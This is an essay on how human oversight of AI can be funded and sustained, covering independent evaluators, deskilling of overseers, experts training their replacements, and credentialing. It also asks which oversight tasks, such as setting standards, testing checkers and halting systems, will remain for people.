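AI companies pay for their own safety staff and for some outside evaluations. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. This slightly overstates the problem, since a few evaluators get their money elsewhere. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators so that they depend less on the companies they judge. Environmental auditors in Gujarat reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool, which is some evidence that this could work.

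Insurers might be better placed to pay for oversight, because they lose money when a check misses something. Catalini and colleagues expect AI suppliers to start selling guaranteed outcomes instead of software, and to cover the loss if their AI fails. Pricing that guarantee requires knowing how often the AI fails, which would create work for verifiers.

So far this is mostly theory. Insurance also covers only losses that someone can claim for. If the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant may never learn of the mistake, so an insurer would have little reason to pay anyone to look for such cases. Catalini and colleagues also expect the best experts to gather in a few firms rich enough to bear large losses. Overseers at those firms might earn a lot, but smaller companies could have only machine checks.

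### Donors and governments

Philanthropy can support human overseers, as it does at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Its funders include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individual donors, along with the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones.

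These rules protect METR from the usual pressure on auditors to please a client. But AI companies still give it a significant number of free tokens for running their models, and it needs their cooperation for assessments that rely on non-public information. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, says it also has to compete with those companies for staff, because safety arguments have become too complex for anyone who doesn't follow the latest research. An evaluator that takes no money from the industry therefore still has to pay close to industry wages.

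Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts more kinds of funding. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but some comes from government agencies and large AI companies such as Google. This makes it less dependent on any one donor, but gives readers more reason to ask who paid for a particular piece of work.

Governments can spend more than most donors. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the British government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October 2026. The money doesn't come from the companies whose models the institute tests. But the institute is part of a government department, so it is less formally independent than a regulator with its own board, and ministers who want AI investment may not welcome every finding. The same package included up to £200 million in model credits from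 OpenAI and Anthropic for a separate biosecurity laboratory. The government might find it awkward to publish the institute's bad news about models from two companies it relies on for that laboratory.

The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), is much smaller. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it, plans to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for its tasks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit of one frontier AI company costs $1 million or more, so $28 million would pay for at most 28 audits, even if the centre spent it on nothing else.

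Public money makes the centre's evaluators independent of the companies, but they still depend on politicians. NIST's plan justifies the increase as a way to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad, and evaluators whose budget depends on promoting an industry may hesitate to criticise it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

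A House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money, as it does for other agencies.

### Where beginners learn

People learn to judge work partly by doing it. A junior auditor at the lender learns which details matter and what a bad decision looks like by reading ordinary applications beside a senior colleague. If software reads those applications instead, the lender saves a salary now but may have nobody to replace the senior auditor later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

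In the simplest version of their model, an occupation's experience grows with practice and fades at a steady rate, d:

change in experience per year = real work + simulated practice − d × experience

Experience therefore settles at (real work + simulated practice) ÷ d. If an occupation does one unit of real work and loses a tenth of its experience each year, its experience settles at 10. If automation then removes 80% of the work, experience falls towards 2, but it is still 6.9 after five years and 4.9 after ten. By then, checking a task costs twice as much, if wages stay the same. Automation saves money in the first year, but most of the added cost comes much later, so a manager can easily miss the connection.

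Some evidence supports the first step. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* cites research showing that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. Employers can have other reasons to hire fewer beginners, though, and it is too early to know whether a shortage of experts will follow. AI oversight may be less affected than older professions at first, because it can recruit people who learned to judge evidence in medicine, finance or software. Those occupations are also automating their junior work, so this source of recruits could shrink.

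### Losing a skill already learned

Experienced people can also lose skills when a machine does part of their job. Trattner cites American regulators, who in 2013 urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because automation had eroded their flying skills.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked for the same effect in doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The centres had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in all. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of about a fifth.

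The doctors were experienced, so a fall this large is worrying. But the study was observational, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so fatigue or haste may explain part of the fall. Even the examinations done with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved alone in the earlier period, so something besides lost skill had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

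If the decline was real, it was much faster than the gradual loss in the economic model. Doctors who have done thousands of examinations are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to the machine pointing adenomas out, in which case regular practice without it might restore much of their performance. An employer could check for a similar decline by testing its overseers without AI before it introduces a machine checker and every few months afterward.

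### Experts who train their replacements

Checking AI systems also harms the experts who do it, because each correction can become a training example for the next system. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". An expert gains little by refusing the work, because a competitor can take it for the same pay. It therefore makes sense for each expert to take part, even if all of them lose by it.

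Pharmacists have started to receive such offers. *Distilling AI Workforce-Readiness Competencies for U.S. Pharmacists from Job Advertisements* (Malhotra and Cheung, 2026) found ten American advertisements that explicitly asked pharmacists, or people with pharmacy degrees, to work on AI. Eight came from companies that recruit experts to train or evaluate AI systems. The other two were for a university post and a job at the drug company Novartis, and none was for an ordinary job in a community pharmacy or hospital.

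Eight of the ten advertised jobs involved judging a model's answers or reasoning, for example by looking for wrong doses or dangerous drug interactions. Seven involved writing prompts, patient cases or training material. Employers wanted pharmacists to explain why an answer was unsafe, correct it and write examples of good answers. These explanations, corrections and examples record the judgment that pharmacists kept when technicians took over the final check of the bag.

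This is good evidence that companies are buying the material the Codifier's Curse depends on. It doesn't show that AI has replaced any pharmacists or reduced their pay, and Malhotra and Cheung don't claim that it has. They describe a potential "automation paradox", in which pharmacists make AI better at tasks they used to do themselves. Their sample is small and non-random, and it can't show whether this work is growing because old advertisements disappear from the web. The study itself relied on human oversight, since one investigator checked the preliminary coding of the advertisements that ChatGPT had helped produce.

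Several of the advertisements offered contract work or a place in a pool of experts rather than permanent jobs. Malhotra and Cheung want future research to distinguish lasting professional roles from temporary work training models. Temporary work may be welcome extra income for a pharmacist who still has a licence and patients, but an AI overseer whose whole job is correcting a machine is in a weaker position.

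The curse is probably weaker where experts disagree, because conflicting corrections may mostly teach the machine that the case is hard. The AI safety researchers who rated research proposals agreed with one another only about half the time, so copying their judgment would be difficult even with many more examples.

Professions exist partly to help experts coordinate, which Catalini and colleagues assume experts can't do. A professional body could negotiate terms under which employers may use its members' corrections to train AI, or ask for a continuing payment. Contractors who find work one task at a time through a platform would struggle to enforce such terms. The lender's six auditors could at least ask their employer who owns the notes they write about its machine checker's mistakes.

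### Keeping people in practice

Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as the main remedy for the loss of junior work. AI can invent cases, play a difficult client and explain a trainee's mistakes, at little risk to anyone. In the occupation that lost 80% of its work, 0.8 units of simulated practice a year would keep experience at 10 if trainees learned as much from it as from real work. If they learned only half as much, they would need 1.6 units, more than the occupation's original workload.

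Once machines catch most of the errors, real cases alone won't give trainees enough practice at finding them. A trainee who reads 500 of the lender's decisions in a quarter will find, on average, two or three bad ones. If the trainee reads only decisions the machine checker has passed, the average drops to about one every two quarters. Adding planted errors to the cases would give trainees more practice.

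Catalini and colleagues also point out that simulated exercises can teach people what the occupation already knows, but that AI can learn to do any task a simulator can reproduce perfectly. An imperfect exercise can still be useful if it includes the kinds of mistake that trainees will meet. Exercises help much less with new failures, which overseers can study only by investigating real incidents.

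How people practise also matters. Trattner describes an experiment in which Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics with an AI tutor that gave them answers. They improved a lot during practice, but in an exam without the tutor they did worse than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints did not lower exam results. This is another reason for trainee overseers to read without seeing the AI's conclusions.

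Somebody has to pay for the hours trainees spend practising, which produce nothing their employer can sell. Catalini and colleagues describe the change as one from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". That would favour people with savings or rich employers. A lender that trains an auditor well may also lose them to an AI company that pays more. Governments could spread the cost through a levy on companies that use high-risk AI, much as listed companies fund the American audit regulator. The levy could fund trainees' time and a shared library of test cases, which would need constant additions because both trainees and AI systems would learn the old cases.

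## What work would be left for human overseers?

Training new overseers is worthwhile only if they will have work to do. Some forecasters expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, while others expect AI to take over supervision too. The tasks most likely to remain for people are setting standards, testing AI auditors, settling disputes, taking responsibility and stopping systems, and most of these need few people.

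### A future of supervising machines

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, after which factory work gradually changed from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines and dealing with breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want machines to do. They think market forces will drive most of this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

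But they don't expect people to read every output. They think a company that requires this will either end up with reviewers who approve outputs without really checking them or lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, so even their optimistic forecast includes little work for someone whose job is approving decisions one at a time.

In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) predicts that effort will move from building AI systems to evaluating them, much as work on ships moved from rowing to steering. The talk's best evidence is about reliability, which includes whether an AI agent gives consistent results and copes with small changes. Over about two years, agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. While that gap lasts, somebody has to find out where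 an agent can be trusted.

In a talk, Narayanan calls evaluation very resistant to automation. That is plausible for deciding what to test, but much less so for running the tests, which auditing agents already do. The talk includes no estimate of how many evaluators will be needed.

Critics doubt that the work will last. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites the teams of one human and one computer that Garry Kasparov promoted after losing to a chess computer in 1997. By about 2013, the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* casts doubt on that prediction. It reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August.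 The professionals had been well ahead in spring 2025.

Market forces may not favour careful control either. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. If a hospital doesn't know its doctors are using a tool, its overseers can't audit it.

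In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the two camps jointly support regular checks by independent auditors. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper, and agree that if it arrived within a decade, it would be better than people at moving to new tasks as old ones disappeared. That would undermine the comparison with factory workers, who could move to supervision because the machines could not.

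### Taking professions apart

In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) argue that people rely on experts because nobody can know everything. Society therefore made a "grand bargain" with the professions, giving them exclusive rights over certain work in return for looking after the expertise it required. Susskind and Susskind expect technology to break this work into tasks and move many of them to machines or less expert people. In the medium term, they expect professionals to change roles rather than lose work on a large scale, but in the long run, machines and new kinds of worker to take over much of what traditional professionals do.

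Susskind and Susskind reject professionals' common objection that machines can't exercise judgment. They argue that clients ask for judgment because they are uncertain, and that a machine that handles uncertainty better doesn't need to reason like a professional. Expertise can also be built into a product. A phone version of solitaire doesn't allow illegal moves, so nobody has to watch for cheating. If the lender's software couldn't issue a decision without the required documents, its auditors would no longer need to check for them.

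Narayanan, in slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for the World Bank, uses radiology to question this approach. Projected growth in radiologists' jobs doesn't seem to depend on any known task that they do better than AI, so "maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks". At the Stockholm hospital, AI took over a task, as the Susskinds would expect, but the radiologists stayed, which supports Narayanan's view. AI overseers are less protected than radiologists because many oversight jobs involve little besides checking.

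### Losing influence without a takeover

The bleakest of these forecasts is the "gradual disempowerment" account by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), which Jedlička (2026) summarises in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In this account, machines become more capable than human experts across the economy, culture and government, so organisations replace people with them. As institutions depend less on people, they gradually stop serving human interests, and people have less power to change them. The forecast does not depend on any AI system plotting against people.

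Human oversight could disappear the same way, even if each decision looks reasonable to the person who makes it. Suppose the lender keeps its six auditors, while a rival relies on a machine checker and can therefore offer slightly cheaper loans. The lender loses customers and cuts its audit team. Its regulator, which now uses AI to review lenders' reports, finds nothing wrong.

Jedlička objects that the account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out organised opposition, political conflict and people's reactions to what they expect. A rumour can cause a bank to fail by making customers withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise change politics before the most capable systems exist.

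This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Airline pilots had enough leverage to delay job losses, but content moderators did not. Public anger might also lead to bans on certain uses of AI, which would create no work for overseers.

### When judgment becomes cheap

Many economists hold that AI makes prediction cheap and leaves human judgment scarce. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that this is out of date. An AI model that ranks job applicants, reviews a scientific paper or certifies a compliance report is producing competent-looking judgment at almost no cost. Lovén names four things that become scarce instead:

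| Scarce good | What it means | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Verified signal | A claim that someone has really tested | Auditors have measured the checker's miss rate with planted errors |
| Legitimacy | The social authority to have a judgment accepted | A refused applicant accepts the outcome of an appeal |
| Authentic provenance | A record of which models, data and people produced a result | The file shows which model version refused the loan and who reviewed it |
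| Integration capacity | How much machine judgment people will tolerate from an institution | Customers stay after learning that software makes most decisions |

Catalini and colleagues also treat human verification as scarce, but legitimacy is a separate reason to keep human overseers. Lovén describes legitimacy as a stock that institutions can use up. A court that issues AI-drafted rulings nobody has verified may keep working normally for years while the public stops taking it seriously. People might therefore want a human to decide even when a machine would be just as accurate.

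Lovén's essay is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any of this. "Competent-looking" also covers a wide range of quality. AI models still do poorly at picking the better of two safety research proposals, so sound judgment may remain scarce in some fields, which would help overseers.

A more troubling reply is that legitimacy might not stay with people. Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. By Lovén's own reasoning, an institution gains legitimacy when its decisions turn out to be right, and a reliable machine could help it make such decisions. Lovén suggests practical measures, such as counting how many people choose a human-only service when an institution offers one. If hardly any of the lender's applicants chose it, the lender could reasonably doubt that they cared who decided.

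### Five tasks that might remain

Someone has to decide what an AI system must achieve before anyone can test it, and better prediction doesn't settle that. Suppose two districts each send a lender 1,000 applicants, and 100 people in the first and 200 in the second would fail to repay. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 900 people in the first district and 800 in the second. To approve equal shares, the lender would have to refuse 100 people in the first district who would repay, approve 100 in the second who wouldn't, or do some of both. Whether equal shares are important enough to justify this is a question about fairness.

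The work requires knowledge of lending, discrimination law and statistics, and some understanding of the people affected. It employs very few people, because one standard can serve a whole industry. Legislators, regulators and company boards have a stronger claim than auditors to make the final choice. Overseers would mostly advise them, which Abbott would call an advisory jurisdiction.

**Testing and calibrating machine checkers.** Auditors can use planted errors to decide how readily a checker should raise an alert. If the checker misses a fraction m, the number of planted errors needed to measure it with 95% confidence is roughly:

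planted errors = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) ÷ (margin of error)²

To estimate a miss rate of 20% to within five percentage points, the auditor needs about 246 test cases. At ten minutes each to write and check, they take 41 hours, less than a tenth of one auditor's working time for the quarter. The auditor needs the same number of cases whether the lender makes 10,000 decisions or ten million. The work grows when the vendor updates the model more often or when auditors test more kinds of fault. Measuring ten kinds separately would take about 410 hours, close to one person's full-time work for the quarter.

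Testers need to know statistics, lending and the ways AI systems fail. A better machine could write most of the test cases, but it might leave out errors that both it and the checker tend to miss. People keep this task only while they can supply errors that machines would leave out.

People would still settle disputed findings, such as when two checkers disagree or an applicant challenges a refusal. A person who handles these cases needs to know the rules, question witnesses and explain the result. Suppose the lender refuses 3,000 people in a quarter, 2% ask for a human review, and each review takes 90 minutes. The reviews would take 90 hours, about a fifth of one auditor's time. If 20% asked, the lender would need two auditors.

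Better machines would leave fewer disagreements over facts, but not necessarily fewer appeals, because people also challenge correct refusals. The amount of work for human overseers therefore depends heavily on how easy the lender makes it to appeal.

**Bearing liability.** A person who is liable for a system needs to understand it well enough to refuse to sign off on it. This work could employ one person per organisation, or fewer if several organisations share a contractor. Better machines make signing off less risky, but someone must still compensate the people a system harms, and that can be a company or an insurer. A human is needed only for penalties that a company can't suffer, such as prison or the loss of a professional licence.

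**Holding the power to halt.** The person on call to halt a system has to know what it does, what will happen if it stops and how to keep the service running. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people working 35 hours each, plus extra cover for holidays. If they cover ten systems, that is half a job per system. Automatic cut-offs can already react faster than people, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them. Deciding whether to restart is often harder, when managers are losing money and nobody is sure that the fault has gone.

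Both camps in Kapoor and colleagues' joint essay oppose giving today's AI autonomous control over critical systems. The AI 2027 group would consider handing over important decisions once people had rigorously shown that the AI was safe enough. On that view, people keep even the power to halt AI only as long as they have good reason to distrust it.

### Doing it better, or being the one people accept

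These tasks rest on two kinds of argument, and a better machine threatens them differently.

| Task | Why a person might do it better | Why others might insist on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Knows what affected people will tolerate | People want a say in the rules that govern them |
| Testing checkers | Makes different mistakes from the machines | Few would insist if another test worked better |
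| Settling disputes | Can visit, interview and notice what the file omits | A refused applicant may want a human hearing |
| Bearing liability | No obvious advantage | A court or regulator can punish a person |
| Halting a system | Can weigh effects that the system doesn't record | People distrust a system that no one can overrule |

In *What will remain for people to do*, Daniel Susskind distinguishes preferring a human from believing that a human ought to do the work. The preference can be strong, as in chess, where people still watch human players even though a phone can beat them. But few people enjoy watching an audit, so overseers probably can't rely on that kind of appeal.

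The moral arguments for human oversight apply better to decisions about individual people. Some philosophers hold that only people can exercise moral judgment or bear responsibility. Others value the solidarity between a person who judges and the person judged, because both can reason about what they do. A refused borrower might care about having a human judge, and someone facing a prison sentence almost certainly would.

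Daniel Susskind points out that many arguments for human authority depend on results. If people want a human judge because humans explain their decisions better, that argument fails once a machine explains its decisions better. Only a belief that the process matters regardless of results would hold however much machines improved, and even people who hold it may waver when human decisions lead to deaths. Even if people insist on human authority over AI, that authority may go to a judge, a minister or an elected committee, none of whom has to be a professional overseer.

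Economists offer comparative advantage as a third reason for people to keep working. Even if machines did every task better, it could be more productive to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave other work to people. Similarly, Lionel Messi should play football and leave knitting to others, even if he could knit faster than anyone else. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage, and overseers can take little reassurance from it when another machine check costs almost nothing.

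### Three credentials for one hospital model

In a talk, Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. One reader of the talk pointed out that a crane operator also has regular training, a licence and an employer with insurance. Lovén asks what a licence should certify when a machine produces much of the licence holder's judgment, and briefly suggests three answers.

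A hypothetical hospital treats 80,000 emergency patients a year and wants an AI model to decide who should see a doctor first. The person who has to approve the model might face problems like those of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

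Lovén's first option is a credential for using AI in one narrow workflow, similar to the type rating a pilot needs for a particular aircraft. The hospital's approver would qualify in emergency triage with this kind of model. Training could cover the sepsis failure, so that the approver would know to ask when each piece of information becomes available. The credential would be meaningful to employers and fairly quick to earn. But it ties the holder's expertise to something that may soon change, which Abbott considered a weak basis for a profession. If the vendor replaced the model twice a year, the approver might spend a lot of time requalifying.

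The second option is to make whoever signs the AI's output strictly liable for it, so that an injured patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the model harmfully delayed one patient in 2,000, and each case cost $100,000, the signer would owe $4 million a year. No salaried employee could pay that, so an insurer would have to. According to an interview in Farsight, once people can measure a risk they can price it, which gives companies a reason to pay for better checks. An insurer might well demand a local trial before covering the triage model.

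Liability would give the approver a reason to look for problems, but not the skill or time to find them. It would also encourage too much caution, because patients could claim against the approver for harm from a bad model, but not for harm from slow manual triage after the approver rejected a good one. If the hospital bought the insurance and chose the approver, it might pick someone willing to sign without asking many questions.

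**The third option is to certify the workflow instead of the person.** Auditors would examine the whole arrangement, as finance firms already do for some investment research under European market rules. At the hospital, they would check the model version, the data it receives, whether nurses judge patients before seeing its ranking, and what happens when it fails. They could run the model in the background before it affected anyone. If the vendor promised that it would catch 80% of sepsis cases, the auditors would expect it to flag about 40 of 50 patients with sepsis. A tool that missed two-thirds would flag about 17, a gap large enough to see without a subtle statistical test.

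This option would have been the most likely to catch the sepsis tool's failure, because it tests the model where people will use it. It gives individual overseers less secure jobs. A team of three spending three weeks at each hospital could certify about 15 a year, so each hospital would support a fifth of a job. Machines could take over the monitoring between visits.

The hospital could also combine these options. It could require a workflow certificate signed by a lead auditor with a credential in emergency triage, and make that auditor liable for negligence rather than for every bad outcome. The certificate would have to lapse whenever the vendor made a significant change to the model, or the hospital could be relying on an audit of software it no longer used.
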